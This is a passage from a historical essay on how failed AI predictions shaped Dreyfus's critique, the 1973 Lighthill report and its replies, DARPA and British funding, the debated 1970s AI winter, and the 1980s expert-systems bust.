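By 2025 and 2026, ordinary digital computers could do much of what these critics had ruled out. Their criticisms seem to have held up better for programs with hand-written rules than for digital computers in general.

| Claim | Hand-written symbolic programs | Digital computers in general |
|---|---|---|
| No program can work out which "pen" is meant (Bar-Hillel) | Mostly right: nobody managed to write down enough everyday knowledge | Wrong |
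| Natural language needs an understanding that digital programs can't have (Dreyfus) | Mostly right | Wrong, if we judge by performance |
| Digital programs can't recognise varied and distorted patterns flexibly (Dreyfus) | Mostly right | Wrong |
| Chess programs had nearly reached their limit by 1972 (Dreyfus) | Wrong | Wrong |

Current chatbots easily explain Bar-Hillel's sentence. It is famous and may have been in their training text, but they also handle most new sentences of the same kind. Programmers trained a large network to predict the next piece of text, and the training adjusted billions of numbers in the network to improve its predictions. What the network learned about boxes and pens is spread across those numbers, and nobody gave it a list of their sizes.

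Dreyfus was right that people couldn't write down all of our everyday knowledge as rules. He was wrong to think that a digital computer could use only knowledge that people had made explicit. A neural network can use knowledge that nobody has spelled out, even though it runs as exact arithmetic on separate symbols and is as digital as any machine he criticised. Bar-Hillel was more careful in one respect. He said he didn't believe that machines without sophisticated learning would ever translate consistently well, which left room for machines that had it.

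Claude Shannon came closer than either of them. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Dreyfus quoted this with approval. Shannon was thinking of a new type of machine, but programmers got much the same property from software running on ordinary computers.

The result in chess was similar. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself. It used a trained network to choose which moves to examine, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. This is at least roughly equivalent to noticing the undefended rook, though AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a person does.

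Dreyfus's defenders can reply, with some justification, that trained networks are the kind of alternative he was asking for. In a later article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted symbolic AI, which relied on logic and treated intelligence as problem solving, with attempts to simulate neurons, which relied on statistics and treated it as learning. The success of the second approach supports his attack on the first, but it also refutes his claim that digital computers could not do the work.

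By 1972 Dreyfus had come to stress the importance of the body. Oettinger summarized his new position as saying that computers are limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body". Chatbots count against this view, since they handle everyday language well without bodies. Papert had mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, and such arms have since beaten amateurs. But robots are still much clumsier than people in unfamiliar surroundings, so this part of his critique has held up better than the rest.

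### What the critics said about warnings

In the 1965 report, Dreyfus discussed what computers can do but not whether very capable ones would be dangerous. In the 1972 book he briefly took up a warning from Minsky, who had written in *Science Journal* that machines might learn to improve their own problem-solving ability. Minsky thought that past some threshold the improvements might come faster and faster, and that "it may be hard to perfect a reliable 'governor'" for them. The warning appeared under Minsky's own name, unlike the remarks in *Life*.

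Dreyfus answered by returning to Simon's predictions. Fourteen years later, he wrote, "we are being warned that it may soon be difficult to control our robots", and it was high time to compare the original prophecy with reality. After reviewing the record on chess and theorems, he concluded that despite the "predictions, press releases, films, and warnings", AI was still a promise and not an accomplished fact.

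Dreyfus clearly used Simon's failed forecasts to discredit a warning about uncontrollable machines, eleven years before Weizenbaum used the same forecasts against Feigenbaum. Dreyfus also had philosophical reasons for doubting that digital computers could become so capable, and he would presumably have dismissed the warning even if Simon had never made a forecast. But he chose to begin with the failed forecasts, and he listed warnings together with press releases and films.

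Dreyfus's answer was reasonable about "soon", since no machine of 1972 was anywhere near designing its own successors. But Minsky's warning was mainly about what might happen after machines passed a threshold, and the chess results could show only that they hadn't reached it. Dreyfus didn't say whether a governor would work if machines did reach it.

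## How did the Lighthill report use past failures against new claims?

Dreyfus could embarrass AI researchers, but he had no say over their grants. In Britain, a similar argument reached the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science. The SRC was getting more and more applications for work on AI, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion of the field. Lighthill held Newton's old chair at Cambridge, was famous for his work on fluid flow, and claimed no previous knowledge of AI.

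Lighthill dated his text July 1972, and the council published it early in 1973 with replies from four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). He presented his part as a lay person's view, formed in two months of reading and talking to researchers. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an estimate that the work took thirty-nine whole days, for which Lighthill charged £12.60 a day. A contributor to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a later journal exchange, defends the choice of an outsider as normal British practice.

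### The three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose and gave each kind a letter:

- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating or assembling products.
- Category C, computer study of the central nervous system, uses programs to model how brains and minds work, so that scientists can compare the models with data.
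- Category B is the "bridge" between the other two, and consists of building robots. By a robot he meant a device or program that mimics some human ability without doing a useful job, for example by playing chess or stacking toy blocks.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and belonged naturally to older fields. The justification for B had to come from what it contributed to the other two. If it contributed little, there was no reason to treat AI as one subject, and AI projects could compete for money with other projects in engineering or biology. He also put programs meant to solve problems of every kind in B, so nearly all the hopes for human-level machines depended on the category he trusted least.

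Lighthill wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. He called the idea highly uncertain, but cited as evidence that most robots played with bricks, puzzles and picture books.

Donald Michie had the most to lose of any researcher. He had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, the longest-established in Britain. In the 1960s he had given the council a picture of the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill's picture is so similar that he must have taken it from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

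### "Past disappointments"

The longest part of the report is titled "Past disappointments". Lighthill wrote that most people who had entered the field with high hopes around 1950, and even around 1960, now confessed to disappointment, and that no part of AI had had the major impact they had promised. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion in the number of possible groups of facts as a store of knowledge grows. Twenty facts allow about a million groups, and forty allow about a trillion.

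Lighthill noted that governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, as the American committee had found in 1966. Programs could recognise speech only if the vocabulary was very small, and he judged that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Printed letters had proved surprisingly hard for programs to read, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". In theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. The best chess programs played at "experienced amateur" standard, like county club players in England, and masters beat them easily.

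Conventional engineering had done better over the same years. Lighthill's example was an automatic aircraft landing system, for which the British authorities had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. John McCarthy later objected, reasonably, that this system could rely on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip without radio and avoid its cows and potholes would need AI.

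Lighthill did find successes, such as DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It did well because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail. He concluded from DENDRAL and chess that programs worked when people filled them with knowledge of one narrow subject, and that general methods kept failing. This was a stronger argument than a list of missed dates because it gave a reason why machines with wide abilities might be far off.

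Lighthill also addressed the best new evidence against his view. Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, had written a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, and some researchers had become optimistic again. Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks. He argued that a much wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

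### The letters about the year 2000

While Lighthill was preparing his report, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that AI was another step in evolution, that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill accepted that judging AI by its achievements might seem fairer than judging it by early expectations. He discussed the expectations anyway because some people were still making "wild predictions". He wrote that anyone who heard such claims in 1972 would do well to check "the predictions of the past against performance" and consider how likely the new predictions were to come true.

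Lighthill applied the credibility discount in a report for people who decided on grants, advising them to trust new forecasts of superhuman machines less because earlier forecasts about AI had failed. He didn't ask whether his correspondents had made any of the failed forecasts. Elsewhere he acknowledged that the published predictions had gone beyond what most researchers themselves expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the rest of the field.

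The advice was mild, though, and his comparison was incomplete. He described the performance at length but didn't quote or date any old predictions. Some of the boldest were still open in 1972. Simon's twenty-year forecast for machines to do any human work had eight years left, and Minsky's "generation" had about twenty. Most of the forecasts that had clearly failed by then concerned narrower achievements, such as chess and translation. These failures were a good reason to distrust the field's sense of timing, but only indirect evidence about human-level machines.

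Lighthill also reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century. He recommended looking at chess programs to decide between this view and that of the letter writers. Chess would set human judgement and flexibility against a machine's speed, and computer manufacturers had an incentive to pay for a spectacular win. The results were discouraging after about twenty-five years of work.

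Chess turned out to be a poor test of progress toward all-purpose intelligence. A machine beat the world champion in 1997, within the period Lighthill was considering, but no all-purpose intelligence had appeared by 2000. Lighthill was right to doubt the letter writers' dates, but anyone still using his test in 1997 would have concluded that their predictions were about to come true.

Lighthill did not name the letter writers. I. J. Good is among the fifty or so people he thanks, and Good's 1970 forecast, which gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years, would fit the letters. But the list doesn't show that Good wrote one, since according to Michie, several leading Americans, including McCarthy and Minsky, were on it only because Lighthill had read their publications.

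### A promise or a danger?

Lighthill treated superhuman machines as a promise that researchers were using to support their subject. He said nothing about whether people could control such machines or what might happen if they couldn't, although "awe-inspiring" can suggest fear as well as hope. He mentioned *Frankenstein* only to show how long robots had captivated the public. The Edinburgh scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins came closest to a warning in the exchange. He feared that advanced automation might "inflict multiple injuries on human society" if its developers ignored the study of human thought, but he meant automation in general, not machines that surpass people.

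The report is good evidence that Lighthill, as an adviser, discounted promises of superhuman machines, but it contains no evidence that he dismissed a warning about them. Dreyfus did argue against such a warning in the same year, when he used Simon's failures to counter Minsky's worry about control.

One of Lighthill's rules would still have excluded many warnings. He regarded speculation about anything after the end of the century as too uncertain to mention, or to influence "any present research decisions whatever". This was sensible for a council choosing between grant applications, since almost any project can promise benefits in thirty years' time. But it is a bad rule for dangers, because a council that followed it in 1972 would have ignored a harmful machine expected in 2005, even if the precautions were likely to take forty years. Good, by contrast, had argued in 1970 for discussing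 the danger early.

### The printed replies

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, answered Lighthill in August 1972. He kept the letter B but said it should stand for "basic" research. Its aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains used them or anyone could sell the result. Lighthill had given no reason why this wasn't worth doing.

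Sutherland also argued that robots were useful for science. Researchers who describe a scene to a program in neat statements do much of the work of seeing without noticing it. When they connected a camera instead, they found that shadows produce lines where there are no edges and that some real edges produce no line. A program has to use information about solid objects to work out which lines mark real edges.

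Sutherland called the failure of the "wilder forecasts" irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He thought it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in twenty-five years what evolution took a million years to produce. He was right that somebody else's promise of a thinking machine doesn't make a program that can interpret shadows any worse. But the council also had to judge what researchers were likely to achieve with the next grant, and the record of past optimism was relevant to that.

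He conceded that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately, and wanted good students to train in America first.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities too varied for a single policy. He believed it would be as disastrous to decide that AI was bad and deny it funding as to decide that it was good and give it privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins also agreed with most of the report. He thought AI was valuable mainly because it forced psychologists to state their theories precisely enough to run on a computer, and he suggested "cognitive science" as a name for the subjects that would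 benefit.

Michie opened his reply with a 1953 quotation from Maurice Wilkes, a pioneer of British computing. Wilkes said that people who passionately deny that machines can think often attack the designers for claims the designers never made. The quotation was well chosen but only partly fair. Most AI researchers had published no forecast of human-level machines, but some of the most famous had, and Lighthill had received new forecasts by mail.

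Michie complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the American leaders of the field or asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which aircraft engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics, and argued that nobody would call the science that links aircraft to birds "building wind tunnels". He also pointed out that another panel, of computer professionals, had just advised the council to give machine intelligence special encouragement, which meant Flowers had expert advice on both sides.

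### McCarthy's review and the televised debate

McCarthy's 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* made much the same complaint as Sutherland. It argued that Lighthill's three categories had no place for AI's main scientific task, which was to study how problems can be solved, regardless of what solves them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

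McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on technical points. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. Lighthill had said that the intelligence in a chess program lay in the formula it used to evaluate positions. McCarthy replied that the first programmers had thought so too, until experiments showed that programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right moves. He still had £250 staked on the bet with David Levy, and said he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose it.

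McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, agreed with Lighthill that some predictions had been inflated and had embarrassed the field. He wrote that every so often somebody invents a general scheme that seems able to handle any problem once people supply the facts. In two cases, including the General Problem Solver, this had led to published predictions of what computers would do by certain dates, and the inventors were mistaken. He said it would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI if such people expressed their hopes more cautiously. He still believed that general machine intelligence was possible and that one of these schemes would probably succeed eventually.

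In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on television in the BBC's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973). McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in a computer file dated 22 June. He planned to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants, to make the point that chess, like the fruit fly, is convenient for experiments. He also suggested that psychoanalysing the decision to have a fluid dynamicist judge AI might be more useful than psychoanalysing people who want to program intelligence.

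Another note reads, "To make machines as intelligent as humans may take a long time." McCarthy asked why anyone should say that the field had failed after twenty-five years. This was a good answer to Lighthill, but an awkward one for McCarthy if he had really hoped in 1963 to reach that goal in ten years.

### Why the council wanted the report

Agar argues that Lighthill condemned category B because he believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. In the 1950s he waited sixteen months to publish a paper that founded a new branch of acoustics, so that he could rewrite it in a form aero-engine designers would understand. Given this belief, he would probably have harshly criticized work on robots that stacked toy blocks even if nobody had made predictions about them.

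Agar also found that the council had given its supposedly independent adviser a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on his work, describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the council's worries about cost. Edinburgh was pressing for the expensive American computer that most US laboratories used. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

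The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, says that AI at Edinburgh also attracted hostility from other departments, which had heavy teaching duties and watched the AI groups collect talent and publicity. These motives make it hard to say how much the failed forecasts mattered. Lighthill clearly used the forecasts in his argument, but the council may already have wanted to spend less on Michie and used their failure as a respectable reason it could publish. Haigh adds that AI researchers had made themselves easy to attack by blurring the line between particular techniques and general intelligence in their promises.

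### British laboratories after the report

According to a later overview in the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among the British academic establishment, including the council. Research continued on a smaller scale. The overview gives no figures for grants or jobs, and Sutherland's remarks show that a well-informed supporter already thought British work was weak before the council published anything.

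In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten others from four American institutions wrote to Flowers to try to help, and Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute did the same two weeks later. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill told the new head of the council that his report had "greatly helped" AI work at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university could reorganise while "Michie moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record. Other advisers, including Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years before, had just recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

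Opinion had changed by September 1982, when the council held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that rely on extensive specialist knowledge, and accepted its findings. Work on these systems became part of the Alvey Programme, a large government scheme for computing research that began the next year, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The new name avoided the words "artificial intelligence", and the emphasis on detailed knowledge was close to what Lighthill had recommended.

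### Lighthill's own forecast

Lighthill ended with a prediction for the next twenty-five years, to 1997. He expected automation and brain modelling to make substantial progress, each by moving closer to the fields that used it. He thought general robot building would keep missing its aims and lose prestige, then funding. He also expected the "always fragile unity" of AI to rupture, but only slowly and "in due course", which left the timing open.

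In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He was right in one respect, since the expert systems of the time were as specialised as he had expected. By the 1990s, researchers in vision, speech and language also had their own conferences and journals, and often had little to do with one another.

But AI didn't break up. American researchers founded a national association for it in 1979, and universities went on teaching it as a single subject. When funding dried up in the late 1980s, expert systems suffered badly, although they were the kind of specialised, practical work that Lighthill had expected to prosper.

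Brain research and automation were also more useful to each other than Lighthill thought. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten numbers, and banks used the networks to read cheques. Their design was loosely inspired by studies of the visual cortex, so ideas from category C had helped to solve a problem in category A that Lighthill had considered out of reach.

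Lighthill's forecast was about half right by its deadline and has become less accurate since. Trained networks became the main approach in vision, speech and translation, and researchers in those areas now share more of their methods than they did in 1972. A single chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph, though nobody built it for any one of those jobs. Lighthill had called such general systems unrealistic in the twentieth century but declined to make any claim about the twenty-first.

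## Did broken promises cause an AI winter in the 1970s?

In the standard account of the 1970s, the founders of AI promised too much and their sponsors eventually lost patience. Funding for machine translation stopped after the American committee on the subject reported in 1966. After Lighthill's report came out in 1973, the British government ended its support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA (formerly ARPA) also cut its AI spending. According to this account, the result was a first AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980.

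Wikipedia gives those dates, and Thomas Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the story. Some well-informed writers also link the cuts to the failed promises. Garvey writes in Technology's Stories that when the 1970s began and the thinking machines had not arrived, "ARPA sobered up and began to cut AI funding."

If broken promises caused an AI winter in the 1970s, powerful people noticed the failed forecasts and acted on them. But Haigh argues in *Communications of the ACM* that the first AI winter never happened, and that DARPA had other reasons to become stricter.

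### Cuts to translation and neural networks

The 1966 committee, known as ALPAC, worked for the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. It studied only translation, and its report did little harm to the rest of AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, ARPA increased Stanford's allocation in 1965, which let the university start five large AI projects. In 1966, the year of the ALPAC report, the Stanford Research Institute set up the AI centre that built Shakey.

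Neural networks had a similar setback. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving some limits on what simple networks could do. Russell and Norvig, whose AI textbook Muehlhauser quotes, write that funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. ARPA kept funding symbolic AI, including Minsky's own laboratory. Sponsors in the 1960s could evidently give up on one kind of AI without giving up on the others.

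### Haigh's numbers

Haigh's first piece of evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

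His second piece of evidence is that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980 in the large collection of books covered by Google's Ngram Viewer.

These numbers show a growing field, but they are weak evidence about funding. Suppose DARPA had halved its grants to three laboratories with 300 researchers between them, while 2,000 students and programmers elsewhere became interested in AI. Membership would have risen sharply as funding fell. Something like this could have happened, because computing was attracting far more students. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later.

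Word counts are an even less direct measure of funding. A book that attacks AI uses the phrase as often as one that praises it, so Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* would count as growth. Haigh also found that the phrase stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was paying for new laboratories and projects. The count doesn't reliably follow funding, so a rise in it doesn't rule out a shortage of money.

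Haigh writes that any DARPA slowdown would have hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and that their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. In later histories, their bad years could then have been presented as the whole field's. This is a plausible explanation of how the story of a 1970s AI winter spread, but it is consistent with those laboratories having had a real winter.

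### What happened at DARPA

Haigh instead attributes the stricter funding to a law. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the armed forces had too much influence over university research, and Congress told the Department of Defense to pay only for work with a direct military use. The law applied to all kinds of science, so AI researchers would have had to justify their grants in military terms even if a computer had become world chess champion by the predicted date.

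Haigh dates the law to 1973, but the National Research Council dates it to 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. The earlier date makes it even less likely that the law was a response to AI's failures, since Lighthill hadn't yet started work on his report. It also leaves a gap of about five years before the supposed winter, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

The people who ran the agency may explain part of the gap. Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI its own line in the budget, so officials had to defend it to the Pentagon and Congress. George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, became director of DARPA in 1975. In an interview quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Newell recalled Heilmeier's attitude as "We have spent $35 million getting this started", followed by a demand that researchers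 now deliver.

Heilmeier was clearly impatient, but an official who inherited a large bill might have asked the same of a field that had never made a forecast. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes his years as the first prominent period in which DARPA took a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services, and the years after 2001, under a different director, as another.

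Lighthill did have some influence in America. The National Research Council says his report led the Department of Defense to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI work, and that the panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and into research with a definite military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots.

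DARPA's speech programme also ended in these years. Roberts started it in 1971 and wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA paid $3 million a year for five years. Carnegie Mellon's program HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed. DARPA didn't pay for the second five years Roberts had intended.

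The researchers on DARPA's speech programme lost their funding after arguably doing what they had promised. In the conference discussion printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Ron Ohlander of DARPA said he thought the agency had sacrificed the speech programme for newer projects, though he hadn't been there at the time and was repeating what others had told him. He added that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact."

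The National Research Council agrees about the main university laboratories. It says DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", though officials wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. It gives these amounts for different parts of American spending:

| Period | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | AI's share of Project MAC, a large ARPA project at MIT | About $0.8 million a year |
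| 1971–1976 | DARPA's speech programme | $3 million a year |
| 1984 | DARPA's basic AI research | $21.6 million |
| 1984 | All federal AI research | $105.6 million |
| 1988 | All federal AI research | $274 million |

Prices in America roughly doubled between 1974 and 1984, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the rise. The table is missing data from the disputed years, so to test the story of a DARPA winter properly, we would need the agency's total AI spending for each year from 1970 to 1980.

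For Britain, the evidence is mostly about institutions. The claim about all but two universities comes from an AI history that Muehlhauser quotes, and Russell and Norvig write that the Alvey Programme restored the money that Lighthill's report had cut. Neither source gives a sum. Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh was the most important British centre, so a cut there could have mattered more than the loss of several small groups elsewhere. The case for a winter in the 1970s is still stronger for Britain than for America, given the loss of confidence that followed Lighthill's report.

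### What insiders remembered

Nils Nilsson helped build Shakey and worked at the institute that lost its robot funding, so he had more reason than most to remember a winter. But in a history published in 2009, he called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. He acknowledged that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill's report had made basic research harder, but said the promise of important applications had kept up total funding from government and industry.

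Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gave the standard account more support. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that unfulfilled hopes would again lead to great disappointment. In Winston's version, the shortage of money came first and led researchers to exaggerate more.

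Ohlander's account is useful because he spoke in 1984, before the story of a 1970s winter had taken shape. He listed possible futures for AI, from continued boom to complete collapse. One of the milder ones was disillusionment and some retrenchment, which might return the field to where it had been "four or five years ago". That was 1979 or 1980, near the end of the supposed first winter, and he ranked a return to those conditions as better than an AI winter.

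If there was an AI winter in the 1970s, it was mainly in researchers' expectations. They could lose confidence in their most ambitious goal while keeping their grants. Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he thought the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations often failed on larger tasks.

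### The boom in expert systems

In the 1980s, sponsors spent far more on AI than before. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) describes how Edward Feigenbaum and others turned expert systems into a business. An expert system had two main parts, a set of rules and an "inference engine" that applied them. To write the rules, "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, ran a first version on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the specialist what to change. A rule for assembling computers might be to add a cable if an order includes a disk drive but no cable for it.

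The most famous expert system, XCON, turned customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed plans for the factory. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the large computer maker that sold the VAX. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and that nearly every major American corporation had an AI group.

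Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing program, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. All three depended on technology that didn't yet exist, and DARPA assumed that faster computers would make existing methods good enough.

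### The 1984 panel

Some researchers thought the new promises were becoming excessive. At the American AI association's conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) opened a panel by describing the worst case, which he didn't think was very likely. Within five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail to move, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the "nuclear winter" that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

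Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Big companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. When those groups failed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. He admitted that ten years earlier a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and that he might not manage in fifty years what he had hoped to do in ten.

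John McDermott disagreed with the panel's premise. He thought customers who had expected too much of AI would become better informed and keep using it, but many soon gave up.

Later summaries of the meeting are not always reliable. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, and describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to sponsors. But Minsky wasn't on the panel, though he may have said something similar elsewhere at the meeting, and Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". The article also calls the two men survivors of the "winter" of the 1970s, but nobody seems to have used that name until the 1980s.

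### The bust

Drew McDermott's worst case came fairly close to happening. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then had to hire other specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. John McCarthy called such systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing effort towards problems such as weather modelling.

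Disappointment with AI was one of several causes. Several companies had sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Their market collapsed in 1987, largely because ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun were improving quickly. Reagan-era budget cuts also affected DARPA's programme.

Funding in this period is a little better documented than in the 1970s, and it fell later than the word "collapse" suggests. Total federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million that year. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. A review published in 1997 put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, well below the billions that Russell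 and Norvig give for 1988, though their figure also covers robots, vision systems and specialised hardware.

At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases then fell steeply, and by 2010 mentions of artificial intelligence were below a third of their peak and still falling. Barbara Grosz, who led the American AI association from 1993 to 1995, recalls in *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) that its members still worried about a winter in those years. Word counts overstate the decline in research, since some researchers had begun calling their work other names. Haigh also notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

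Broken promises explain this winter better than the one in the 1970s. People had paid for particular products that turned out to cost too much to maintain or didn't work, and many stopped paying.

### Paying for AI without expecting superhuman machines

If the forecasts of 1957 to 1970 ruined the field's credibility with governments, the damage didn't last long. Japan, the United States and Britain all began large programmes within about ten years of Lighthill's report. Feigenbaum, who had warned about Japan, had even been a student of Herbert Simon.

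But Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. His collection of forecasts includes only three predictions of human-level machines from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power and none closely connected with expert systems. The return of funding is therefore poor evidence that anyone had regained faith in human-level machines.

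The exception was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s at a research consortium of American companies. He wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and estimated that writing down the first part would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc grew to about 30 million rules but did not become the machine he had hoped for. Its failure is somewhat relevant to whether machines can reach human-level intelligence, at least by Lenat's method, while the cost of maintaining XCON is almost irrelevant to that question.

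John McDermott, a speaker on the 1984 panel, said that some people outside the field had a science-fiction view of computers in general, but he didn't find that they expected "super-intelligent computer programs" soon. When he discussed a particular task with them, he often had the grander idea of what a program could do. This is consistent with customers discounting claims about superhuman machines, but they may simply have been thinking about their own jobs, where existing computers were plainly limited.

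The journalist Mitchell Waldrop had just attended a public seminar on AI organised by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, where he met exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears that seemed just as strong. People were afraid that computers would help the powerful to watch and manipulate them, take their jobs, and make them cogs in a machine. Waldrop urged AI researchers to take these worries seriously, as physicists were expected to do with arms control. The people he met still listened to warnings about computers, though they mostly feared what other people would do with the machines.

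The bust may still have made listeners more skeptical of superhuman machines, because the failed products and the old forecasts were both called "AI". In the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence* (Haigh), Haigh treats AI as a brand that connects even a small, limited program with the larger project of building a mind. A company that had wasted money on an expert system could easily conclude that "AI" didn't work. This makes later dismissals hard to interpret. A skeptic who heard Vinge's warning in 1993 might have been thinking of Simon's chess forecast, or of the expert system that his own employer had just thrown out.

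## Did AI researchers stop speaking of human-level machines from the 1980s to the 2000s?

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote that AI researchers no longer talked about replicating the full power of human intelligence. A few still did, but most of the field's work between about 1980 and 2005 had much narrower aims, such as diagnosing infections or recognising speech.

The researchers may have stopped believing that human-level machines were near, and so had nothing to announce. Or some may have kept hoping for such machines but stayed quiet for fear that colleagues and sponsors would think less of them. Only that fear would count as a stigma. If it was common, the failed forecasts made outsiders doubtful and also silenced some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

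### The count of forecasts

Muehlhauser's collection has three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it.

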